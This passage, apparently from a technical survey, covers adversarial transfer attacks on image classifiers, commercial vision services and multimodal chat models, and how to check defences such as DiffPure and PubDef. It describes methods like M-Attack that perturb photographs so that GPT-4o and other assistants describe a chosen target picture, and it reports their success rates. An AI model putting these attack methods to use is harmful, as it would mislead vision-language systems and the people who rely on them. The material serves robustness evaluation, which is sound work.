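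The same researchers tested gender classification on 200 face photographs with the three services that offered it. The label problem does not arise in this task because each face gets one of two answers. Average error rates ranged from 2.8% (Amazon labelling women as men) to 11.7% (Baidu labelling men as women).

The paper also compares its results with findings from laboratory tests:

| Laboratory finding | Result on the services |
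|---|---|
| Single-step attacks transfer better than iterative ones | Held |
| Targeted attacks almost never transfer | Held in part: matching rates were low but above zero |
| A larger $L_\infty$ budget improves transfer | Held in part: success followed the $L_2$ size much more closely |
| Simpler surrogates transfer better | Failed: VGG-16 beat both shallower and deeper VGG networks by about 8 points |
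| VGG surrogates transfer best | Failed: no family of surrogates was best throughout |
| A larger gap between the surrogate's top two logits improves transfer | Failed: the gap between the top two probabilities was a better guide |

Not all of these differences come from the services. When the researchers attacked a local VGG-16 using ResNets of three depths, the middle depth again transferred best, so the finding about simple surrogates did not hold there either. They also trained or fine-tuned their surrogates on only about 5,000 images from ten classes, which is unusual.

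The result for targeted attacks uses a different definition from the earlier work. Liu and colleagues chose target labels in advance that were far from the true label, whereas in the later paper the target is whatever wrong class the surrogate predicted. A matching rate above zero is also weak evidence of targeted transfer unless it is compared with the rate for the unaltered photographs, which might sometimes match the same class.

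### Google Cloud Vision with newer attacks

Zhao and colleagues tested more recent attacks on Google Cloud Vision at ε = 16/255. They counted an attack as successful whenever the service's top label differed from the one it gave the original image. Some of their success rates are below, with two of their local victim models for comparison. AA moves the surrogate's internal features towards those of another image.

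| Attack | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 | Google Cloud Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.6% | 21.2% | 55% |
| AA | 61.8% | 26.1% | 67% |
| Admix | 86.7% | 26.5% | 67% |
| DI | 99.0% | 36.9% | 65% |
| RFA | 77.7% | 73.3% | 77% |
| CDA (a generator) | 99.2% | 82.1% | 86% |
| GAPF (a generator) | 99.6% | 72.5% | 94% |

The paper concludes that generators are still the strongest attacks on the service, and the gap between GAPF and PGD is large enough that it is unlikely to be chance. The order of the other attacks is much less certain. Of the 25 attacks and variants in the full results, 17 score between 55% and 68%, and 100 images are too few to reliably rank attacks with such similar scores. DI's lead over the other input augmentations doesn't reappear, since all five score between 61% and 67%, but the test is too small to show that the lead has gone.

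The narrow range may also mean that many of these scores are close to the rate at which the top label changes for harmless reasons. The service's top label could easily move from "Dog" to "Mammal" when a picture becomes grainy, and this definition would count that as a success. The service's reported 100% accuracy on clean images doesn't measure how often such changes happen, because the definition compares each picture with the service's own answer to it, which guarantees that score.

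To measure how often the top label changes without an attack, the evaluator can run three controls: resubmit the clean file, submit a copy saved at a slightly different JPEG quality, and submit a copy with random noise at the same ε. If noise alone changed the top label on 50% of images, PGD's 55% would be almost no evidence of transfer, while GAPF's 94% would still be strong evidence that its perturbations do more than noise. GAPF's changes are more visible, so the reversed perturbation would be a fairer control for it than noise.

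### Chat models that describe images

Newer tests target multimodal chat models, which accept an image and answer in sentences. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents M-Attack, which aims to make a chat model describe a chosen target picture instead of the photograph it is given. M-Attack alters the photograph so that random crops of it have representations similar to the target picture's in three public CLIP models, which represent images and text in a shared space. The paper reports success rates above 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1.

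The group measured success with a keyword score and a similarity score. For the keyword score, people gave each target picture several keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake". GPT-4o then looked for these words or near-synonyms in the victim model's description, and the researchers checked 20% of its output by hand. For the similarity score, the victim model captioned both the altered photograph and the target picture, and a language model rated the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.3 counted as a success. Under the judge's instructions, scores from 0.3 to 0.5 mean "Related but not highly similar", and fine details should be ignored.

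The main test used 100 images at ε = 16/255:

| Victim | A quarter of the keywords | Half of the keywords | All keywords | Caption similarity above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 54% | 13% | 95% |
| GPT-4.5 | 82% | 53% | 15% | 95% |
| o1 | 83% | 67% | 20% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 75% | 53% | 11% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 18% | 3% | 29% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30% | 16% | 3% | 37% |

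The success rate against GPT-4o is 95% or 13%, depending on how closely the model's description must match the target picture. The headline figure of over 90% counts any description at least loosely related to the target. Such a description is still a serious failure if the photograph showed something else entirely, but it is a weaker result than an accurate description of the target.

A larger test with 1,000 images shows how much the cut-off matters. AnyAttack is an earlier method that relies on large-scale pretraining.

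| Similarity cut-off | GPT-4o, M-Attack | GPT-4o, AnyAttack | Claude 3.5, M-Attack | Claude 3.5, AnyAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 41.9% | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 8.2% | 5.5% | 4.6% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 1.8% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Even at the lowest cut-off, the success rate against GPT-4o is below 90% on this larger set. On GPT-4o, M-Attack succeeds about twice as often as AnyAttack at 0.3 and more than seven times as often at 0.5, so the looser cut-off understates its lead. On Claude 3.5, AnyAttack is ahead at 0.3 and behind at the higher cut-offs, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

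The success rates are identical at cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.5, and again at 0.6 and 0.7, so the judge's scores evidently fall on a few round values. An evaluator should therefore state whether a score equal to the cut-off counts as a success. The rate against GPT-4o drops by 25 points between the cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.4. If most of the scores behind that drop are exactly 0.3, this choice would determine whether those attacks count as successes at the 0.3 cut-off.

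#### Floors and ceilings for a language-model judge

The comparison of attacks has no row for unaltered photographs. Two unrelated pictures can both contain a man or a tree, so some clean descriptions would match a keyword by accident. If $s$ is the judge's similarity score, τ the cut-off, and $c_{adv}$, $c_{clean}$ and $c_{target}$ the victim's captions of the altered photograph, the clean photograph and the target picture, the attack's net effect is

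$$\Delta(\tau) = \Pr\big[s(c_{adv}, c_{target}) > \tau\big] - \Pr\big[s(c_{clean}, c_{target}) > \tau\big].$$

AttackVLM, an older attack in the same tests, gives a rough estimate of the second term. Against GPT-4o, it reaches a quarter of the keywords on 8% of images at budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, and its similarity rate stays between 1% and 2%. Because the keyword rate doesn't rise with the budget, it probably consists mostly of accidental matches. Such matches are therefore too rare to explain M-Attack's results on GPT-4o, but they matter for Claude 3.5, where M-Attack reaches a quarter of the keywords on 8% of images at 8/255, compared with 5% for AttackVLM.

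Strict measures also need a ceiling, which is the score the target pictures themselves would get. A chat model describing the target picture may not mention every keyword, and two captions of the same picture may not reach a similarity score of 0.9. If GPT-4o mentioned all the keywords for only 50% of the target pictures, M-Attack's 13% would be about a quarter of the ceiling. Captioning each target picture twice would give the ceiling for both measures.

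Neither score measures whether the description still includes the original content. A description of "a dog on a beach, with what looks like a cake" could match the target keywords even though the model recognized the dog. The evaluator should therefore also compare the new description with the one for the clean image. Vague answers and refusals need their own categories. Li, Zhao and colleagues found that when AnyAttack failed on Gemini 2.0, 76% of the responses contained words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Many of those failed attacks may still have stopped the model from describing the photograph properly.

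The choice of judge can introduce bias too. GPT-4o was both a victim model and the judge that matched keywords in the descriptions, and it may match its own phrasing more readily than another model's. In the similarity test, each victim generates its own reference caption, so GPT-4o and Claude are tested slightly differently. Rescoring a sample with a second language model and with people who don't know which victim wrote the text would show how much the choice of judge affects the scores.

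The group also reduced the attack's step size for Claude 3.5 after finding that this worked better, which raised the share of images with a quarter of the keywords from 24% to 31%. Because they chose this setting using feedback from the victim model, the 31% is not a pure transfer result.

These figures describe chat models from early 2025. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) claims a large improvement in average success over earlier methods on ten frontier commercial models and 14 other multimodal models. Its rates can be compared with M-Attack's only if both are measured with the same judge, cut-off and clean control, because changing the cut-off alone can shift a rate by tens of percentage points.

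### When the service changes

A published rate for a service describes the model in use on the day of the test. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* reports that Amazon says its service continues to learn from new data, so the test images could be used to train a later version. The researchers told the companies about their experiment and asked them not to use the uploaded images. Amazon and Baidu confirmed receiving the request.

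An old result may have been correct even if a later test fails to reproduce it. *Unveiling the Safety of GPT-4o* (2024), a study of attempts to make chat models produce forbidden content, found one published image attack largely ineffective, but notes that OpenAI may have changed its safeguards since the attack first appeared. In some categories, it also recorded more successes without any attack than with one, which is a good reason to repeat the clean baseline in every test.

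To make a result interpretable after the service has changed, the evaluator should log:

- the date and time of each request, the service's region, and the exact model version if the provider discloses it;
- a checksum of each submitted file, with its size and format;
- the settings of the request, such as the minimum confidence and the maximum number of labels, or the full prompt and sampling temperature for a chat model;
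- the complete raw response, including scores, refusals and error messages;
- the responses to clean images and noise controls from the same session;
- the judge's model version, prompt, cut-off and individual scores.

If the evaluator sends all of attack A's images on Monday and all of attack B's on Thursday, an update to the service on Wednesday could look like a difference between the attacks. Sending the attack and control images in random order spreads the effect of an update over all of them. Submitting a small fixed set of clean images at the start and end of the test can reveal an unannounced update. Chat models can give different answers to the same image even without an update, so the evaluator should submit each clean image several times to learn how much variation is normal.

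Raw responses also let others apply a different definition of success later without paying for new requests. This is especially useful when the judge is a commercial model, because an update to the judge can change the scores even if the victim's descriptions stay the same. With the stored descriptions, others can score old and new results using the same judge.

The adversarial files are worth keeping for the same reason, and Li, Zhao and colleagues have published theirs. Suppose a set of files fooled a service on 60% of images in March and 35% in September, while the clean error stayed at 5%. The old files have become less effective, but the new model isn't necessarily harder to attack, since its decision boundaries may have moved. To find out, the evaluator would have to make new images with current surrogates and test both sets on the same day.

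## Using transfer attacks to check a defence

An attacker who has a model's weights can do everything a transfer attacker can, since they can ignore the weights and make the image on a surrogate. If transferred images fool a defended model more often than gradient attacks on the model itself do, the gradient attacks have missed adversarial images, either because the defence masks its gradients or because the evaluator ran the attacks badly. In both cases, the model is less robust than the white-box result suggests.

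Comparing a transfer attack with a white-box attack is valid only if both use the same images, norm and ε. Comparing the results image by image can also reveal failures that the overall success rates hide. Suppose a white-box attack fools the model on 300 of 1,000 images and transferred images fool it on 250, including 100 that resisted the white-box attack. The white-box rate is higher, as expected, so the rates alone show no problem. But together the attacks fool the model on 400 images, so its accuracy under attack is at most 60%, not the 70% measured with the white-box attack alone.

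### Signs of masked gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference that claimed white-box robustness. Seven of them relied on masked gradients. The group broke six of the seven completely and one partly. They list five warning signs:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks, including transfer attacks, succeed more often than white-box ones.
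- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial images where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger ε doesn't raise the success rate.

Bit-depth reduction, one of the defences that Zhao and colleagues tested, stores each colour value with fewer bits, here two. If it rounds to the nearest of four evenly spaced levels (0, 85, 170 and 255), values of 120 and 121 both become 85, and the gradient through the rounding step is zero. I-FGSM then has no gradient sign to use and returns the original image. Its success rate would equal the defended model's clean error, 10.9%, for any number of steps and any ε. That can't be the true rate at a large budget, because at ε = 128/255 an attacker can turn every photograph into nearly uniform grey, so a working attack should succeed on almost all of them.

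The transfer test exposes the problem. PGD images made on an undefended ResNet-50 fooled the defended model 100.0% of the time at ε = 16/255. The classifier behind the rounding was apparently the same ResNet-50, since those images fooled an undefended DenseNet-121 only 79.6% of the time. The perturbation survives because rounding preserves it on average. If colour values are spread evenly, raising one by 16 levels has about a 16/85 (19%) chance of moving it across a rounding threshold. Each crossing adds 85 levels, so the average change is still 16.

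To fix the white-box attack, the evaluator keeps the rounding in the forward pass and treats it as the identity in the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If the defence uses random numbers, the evaluator averages the gradient over several runs, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) lists such checks for anyone who proposes a defence. It recommends a transfer attack from a substitute similar to the defended model, at least one gradient-free attack, and a test of whether the attacks have converged. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr et al., 2020) shows how to break thirteen defences whose designers had already tried to adapt their attacks. It argues that no fixed list is enough, and that the evaluator has to work out which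 part the defence depends on, attack that part, and choose a loss that improves as the image gets closer to fooling the model.

If a transfer attack succeeds slightly more often than a white-box attack, the difference may be chance. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked visual question-answering systems built on different image encoders. At ε = 16/255, adversarial images made on one robust encoder, TeCoA, succeeded 34.8% of the time against another, SimCLIP, while a white-box attack on SimCLIP succeeded 33.2% of the time. If they used their usual 500 samples, the gap is eight images. Rerunning the white-box attack with more steps and a few random restarts would show whether it had stopped too early.

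### Why surviving a transfer test shows little

The reverse inference fails because a transfer attack can miss for reasons unrelated to the victim's robustness. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at ε = 4/255 in several ways:

| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| PGD images from a standard ResNet-50 | 0.4% |
| OPS images from a standard ResNet-50 | 2.2% |
| PGD images from an adversarially trained ViT-B | 7.4% |
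| PGD on the victim itself | 32.2% |

Standard surrogates make the defended model look far more robust than it is, as in Awad and colleagues' tests, and here they do so even when they share the victim's architecture. Replacing PGD with OPS, one of the strongest transfer attacks, helps less than switching to a robust surrogate. Even with a robust surrogate, the transfer attack finds fewer than a quarter as many errors as the direct attack, which ran for only ten steps and may have missed some itself.

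A transfer test therefore can't replace a white-box attack adapted to the defence.

### Ten defences under the same attacks

Zhao and colleagues ran their attacks against eleven defences at ε = 16/255, counting Google Cloud Vision as a defence. The table lists the other ten. Most of the attacks used a ResNet-50 surrogate, and every rate includes errors that the defended model makes on clean images.

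| Defence | Method | Clean error | PGD | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDR | reduces bit depth | 10.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% (several) |
| PD | replaces random pixels with their neighbours | 2.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% (several) |
| R&P | resizes and pads at random | 5.9% | 98.2% | 100.0% (DI, TI) |
| HGD | denoiser | 2.0% | 84.5% | 99.9% (IAA, CDA) |
| NRP | purifier | 9.8% | 78.9% | 93.3% (PI) |
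| DiffPure | diffusion purifier | 8.3% | 13.1% | 69.4% (RFA) |
| AT | adversarial training, $L_\infty$ | 22.2% | 22.1% | 62.0% (RFA) |
| FD | the same, with feature denoising | 18.6% | 18.6% | 53.4% (RFA) |
| AT2 | adversarial training, $L_2$ | 23.0% | 61.2% | 87.3% (RFA) |
| PubDef | training against transfer attacks | 4.6% | 48.7% | 99.3% (GAPF) |

The first three defences have almost no effect here. Zhao and colleagues note that earlier work found such defences effective against white-box attacks that used much smaller perturbations and weren't adapted to the defences.

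AT and FD look strong against every attack except RFA, whose surrogate is itself adversarially trained. After allowing for clean errors, RFA flips 51% of AT's correct predictions, while every other attack flips at most about 5%. This is a hard test because the attack budget is twice the one used in training. The mismatch is larger for AT2, which was trained on perturbations with an $L_2$ norm of up to 3, while the PGD perturbations have a norm of about 15. The 61.2% therefore doesn't measure how AT2 performs within the limit it was trained for.

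No defence is best against every attack. NRP does badly against PGD, which fools it on 78.9% of images, but very well against generators such as CDA (3.9%). DiffPure does the opposite (13.1% and 62.0%). Zhao and colleagues attribute this to each defence overfitting to the perturbations used to build it. NRP was trained on smooth perturbations with large shapes, which they call semantic, while DiffPure works with fine-grained random noise. NRP's result against the generator GAP needs a separate check, because GAP fools it on only 2.0% of images, yet it misclassifies 9.8% of clean ones. Perhaps NRP damages clean images more than it damages GAP's.

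### DiffPure

DiffPure adds Gaussian noise to an image, then uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise step by step, to restore the image before classification. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 60 grey levels. A change of 16 levels in one pixel is lost in this noise. But if every pixel in a 16 × 16 patch shifts by 16 levels in the same direction, averaging over the 256 pixels reduces the noise to 60/√256 = 3.75 levels, and the change stands out. The denoiser may then keep it as part of the image.

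This fits Zhao and colleagues' results better than attack strength does. GAPF fools every undefended convolutional network in the test more often than RFA does, but it fools DiffPure on only 28.9% of images, compared with 69.4% for RFA, whose perturbations are smoother.

TransferAttack, by Wang and colleagues, also tests attacks at 16/255. Its version of TI blurs the gradient with a Gaussian kernel, which makes the perturbation smoother. This version fools DiffPure on 32.3% of images, compared with 13.3% for MI-FGSM, but it does no better than MI-FGSM on most undefended convolutional networks and does worse on Swin. Zhao and colleagues' version of TI shifts the image at random without blurring the gradient, and it fools DiffPure on only 16.1% of images, close to the rate for PGD. The two tests differ in other settings, but the results suggest that smoothing explains the higher success rate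 against DiffPure.

Other attacks in TransferAttack do even better. I-FGSM succeeds on 8.7% of images against DiffPure, but PGN succeeds on 44.5% and OPS on 88.9%. How well DiffPure appears to resist transfer attacks therefore depends heavily on which attacks are tested.

Zhao and colleagues contrast these failures with DiffPure's original claim of state-of-the-art white-box robustness, and say that it gives a false sense of security. They say the perturbations are within the claimed norm bounds but don't state those bounds. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced DiffPure, tested it on ImageNet at 4/255, a quarter of the budget Zhao and colleagues used. RFA's 69.4% therefore doesn't contradict the original result, and comparing the two isn't a valid test for masked gradients.

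Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked DiffPure at 4/255, which is a fairer test of the claim. Computing gradients through DiffPure takes a lot of memory, so they made the adversarial images through a lighter diffusion purifier, DDIM with three denoising steps, and then tested them on DiffPure. They placed each purifier in front of the same standard ResNet-50.

| How the images were made | Success against DiffPure |
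|---|---|
| PGD on the classifier, ignoring the purifier | 6.0% |
| Through a mean filter, a simple blur | 7.4% |
| Through DDIM with BPDA and EOT | 15.8% |
| Through DDIM, gradient from one random run | 49.0% |
| Through DDIM, gradient averaged over five runs | 63.6% |
| Through DDIM, gradient averaged over ten runs | 67.4% |

DiffPure misclassified 4.8% of the clean images, and ordinary PGD barely raised that figure. BPDA doesn't help much, because it treats the purifier as the identity when computing gradients, and a diffusion purifier changes even clean images considerably. But DiffPure fails on nearly two thirds of images when the attacker uses a suitable purifier and averages out the randomness. An evaluator who reported only PGD and BPDA would have put DiffPure's accuracy at 84% or more, while the transferred images show that it is at most about 33%.

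The attacker in this test has a large advantage, because it knows exactly which classifier is behind the purifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues correctly reply that a shared classifier doesn't guarantee transfer, since images made through a mean filter with the same classifier still fail to transfer. But a shared classifier may still be necessary. Repeating the test with a different network behind DiffPure would show how much a real transfer attacker could achieve. The advantage doesn't undermine the test as a check of the defence's own claim, because a white-box attacker also knows the classifier.

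### PubDef

PubDef is designed for attackers who make their images on public models, so its claim is narrower than DiffPure's. It trains the defended network on adversarial images from such models, including convolutional networks, transformers and CLIP. Transferred images test this claim directly, whereas a successful white-box attack wouldn't contradict it.

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, attack success rates against PubDef range from 47.0% for AA to 99.3% for GAPF. An undefended Inception v3 has a lower error rate than PubDef under 24 of the 25 attacks and variants, with RFA as the exception. That comparison slightly favours Inception v3, which classified all the clean images correctly by design, and it doesn't separate the effect of the defence from that of the architecture. The right baseline would be PubDef's network with ordinary training.

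These attacks also used a budget of 16/255, four times PubDef's own 4/255, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, so the results show that its protection doesn't extend to the larger budget. A test of PubDef's claim would use 4/255, with surrogates and attacks not used in its training. It should include models released after PubDef, because the set of public models keeps growing.

### Choosing surrogates for a defended victim

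Most transfer benchmarks generate their adversarial images on undefended models. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured how much this understates the threat to defended models. They ran nine attacks with 181 models, 18 as surrogates and the rest as victims. They took the defended models from RobustBench and used its perturbation budgets, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

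The table gives the average drop in defended victims' accuracy beyond their clean error, in percentage points. The defended surrogate is the one with median white-box robustness. VNI-FGSM combines variance tuning with a look-ahead step.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, undefended surrogates | CIFAR-10, defended surrogate | ImageNet, undefended surrogates | ImageNet, defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
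| VNI-FGSM | 3.40 | 17.19 | 1.67 | 8.07 |
| PGN | 3.74 | 16.02 | 1.88 | 7.66 |
| OPS | 4.61 | 10.12 | 3.67 | 6.77 |
| LGV | 3.06 | 6.37 | 1.94 | 2.54 |
| BIA (a generator) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.95 | −0.20 |

The surrogate also changes which attack looks best. OPS is the most effective attack from undefended surrogates, while VNI-FGSM is the most effective from the defended one. LGV gains less from a defended surrogate, perhaps because its fine-tuning at a high learning rate removes some of the surrogate's robustness.

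Fenaux and colleagues summarize the bias by treating the test as a game. The attacker chooses an attack and a type of surrogate, the defender chooses whether to deploy a defended model, and the attacker's payoff is the victim's error rate. Letting the attacker use defended surrogates, rather than only undefended ones, multiplies the expected accuracy loss by 3.73 on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 on ImageNet.

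These ratios apply to the loss beyond clean error. For CIFAR-10 the calculation is

$$\frac{29.47 - 12.28}{16.89 - 12.28} = \frac{17.19}{4.61} \approx 3.73,$$

where 12.28% is the defended models' average clean error. The total error rate rises from 16.89% to 29.47%, a difference of 12.58 points. On ImageNet the difference is 4.22 points, from 32.01% to 36.23%. The ImageNet figure also assumes that the defender deploys an undefended model 11.7% of the time, which is the best strategy in that game. If the defender always deploys a defended model, the ratio is about 2.20.

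The paper's title refers to the separate question of whether a defender loses anything by revealing that a model is defended. When the attacker can choose among all nine attacks, the defender loses only 0.18 points on ImageNet and nothing on CIFAR-10. The evidence for choosing a better surrogate is much stronger than the evidence for keeping the defence secret.

The study's main results use only three defended surrogates per dataset, and the attacker in the game picks the best attack from its results on the victims. Averages over dozens of victims also hide the victims that fail most often. Fenaux and colleagues tested ten defended CIFAR-10 surrogates, found correlations of −0.5 to 0.5 between a surrogate's own robustness and transfer, and concluded that this robustness matters little. With ten models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, so the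 test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

When the defence is a purifier, the strength of the surrogate purifier affects how well the attack transfers. In Wang, Zheng and colleagues' tests, adversarial images made with a mean filter as the surrogate fooled other simple filters almost every time but hardly affected DiffPure, while those made with DDIM worked well against both. This is probably because a weak purifier lets the attack rely on fine detail that a stronger one removes.

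### Do robust models share weaknesses?

Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that training defences towards the same goal leaves them with the same remaining weaknesses, so an attack that breaks one can also break the others. Their evidence is much stronger for purifiers than for adversarially trained classifiers.

At ε = 4/255, the DDIM images succeeded against the eight purifiers tested at rates from 58.0% to 96.2%. Among four adversarially trained classifiers, PGD images transferred 5.8% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for direct attacks. An attacker who uses one of these classifiers as a surrogate therefore succeeds about a fifth as often as one who has the victim's weights. That is more often than with a standard surrogate, but far too rarely to treat breaking one adversarially trained classifier as breaking them all.

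They also report a normalized rate,

$$\mathrm{nTASR} = \frac{\text{transfer success on the victim}}{\text{white-box success on the victim}}.$$

For PGD images from the robust Swin-B tested on the robust ViT-B, this ratio is 13.6/42.0, or 32%. It helps compare victims that differ in robustness, but it also rises if the white-box attack is weak. A value above 1 is the sign of masked gradients described earlier, and shouldn't count as evidence of a shared weakness.

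The group looked for shared weaknesses directly by mapping which pixels each model is sensitive to. In a classifier's map, each colour value gets +1 or −1 according to the sign of its gradient, or 0 if the gradient is tiny. The maps of standard classifiers show almost no similarity to each other, while those of adversarially trained classifiers show consistently positive similarity. This supports the idea that robust classifiers share some directions of attack.

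The maps for purifiers are harder to interpret. A value of +1 means that a pixel stays sensitive to noise, −1 that the purifier smooths it in a stable direction, and 0 that the noise disappears. Two maps can have positive similarity simply because both are mostly −1, even if their patterns are unrelated. For example, if each map marks a random 80% of values as −1 and the rest as +1, their expected cosine similarity is $(0.2-0.8)^2 = 0.36$. The paper reports positive similarity for every pair of purifiers, but this needs to be compared with the similarity of maps whose locations have been shuffled to tell whether the purifiers' patterns match.

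The images for the purifier tests were also less strictly filtered than the paper says. Every system is supposed to have classified them correctly before the attack, but the mean filter, which is deterministic, gets 13% of the clean images wrong. These errors are too few to explain success rates of 58% and above.

The study doesn't test transfer between different kinds of defence. Zhao and colleagues' results provide some evidence on this, since RFA generates its images using an adversarially trained classifier and they fool DiffPure 69.4% of the time. But with perturbations of up to 16/255, this success may be due as much to their size and smoothness as to a weakness that the two defences share.

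### A procedure for checking a defence

1. **Fix the claim.** Use the norm and ε for which the developers claim robustness, and add larger budgets as separate tests. Record the clean error and the effect of random noise.
2. **Choose the surrogates.** Include the victim's own network without the defence, a standard network of another architecture, and several models with the same kind of defence. For a purifier, add a differentiable purifier of similar strength.
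3. **Choose the attacks.** Run plain PGD, a strong augmentation attack, a momentum attack such as VNI-FGSM, and at least one attack that makes smooth perturbations. Against a random defence, test each image several times.
4. **Attack the defended model directly.** Use many steps and several restarts, apply BPDA or EOT where the defence needs them, and write an attack aimed at the part on which the defence depends.
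5. **Start the direct attack from the transferred images.** If it keeps the best image it has seen, it should do at least as well as transfer alone, apart from random variation in the defence.
6. **Combine the results image by image.** Report the share of images that at least one attack fools, alongside each attack's own rate.

| Result | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer succeeds more often than the white-box attack | masked gradients or a faulty attack | repair the attack before reporting any robustness |
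| White-box success is higher, but transfer fools other images | the white-box attack is incomplete | add steps and restarts, and report the combined rate |
| Standard surrogates fail, defended ones succeed | the first surrogates were a poor match | use the defended surrogates to estimate the threat |
| Only smooth perturbations succeed | the defence may suit only fine-grained noise | adapt a white-box attack to produce smooth perturbations |
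| White-box attacks succeed, transfer fails | protection depends on keeping the weights secret, or the surrogates are poor | try more surrogates with the same kind of defence |
| Transfer succeeds only above the claimed ε | the claim may still hold | report how far the protection extends |
| Everything fails, but nobody has adapted an attack to the defence | little evidence either way | write the adapted attack |
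| Everything fails, including a well-tested adapted attack | good evidence of robustness at that budget | publish the code and weights so that others can try |
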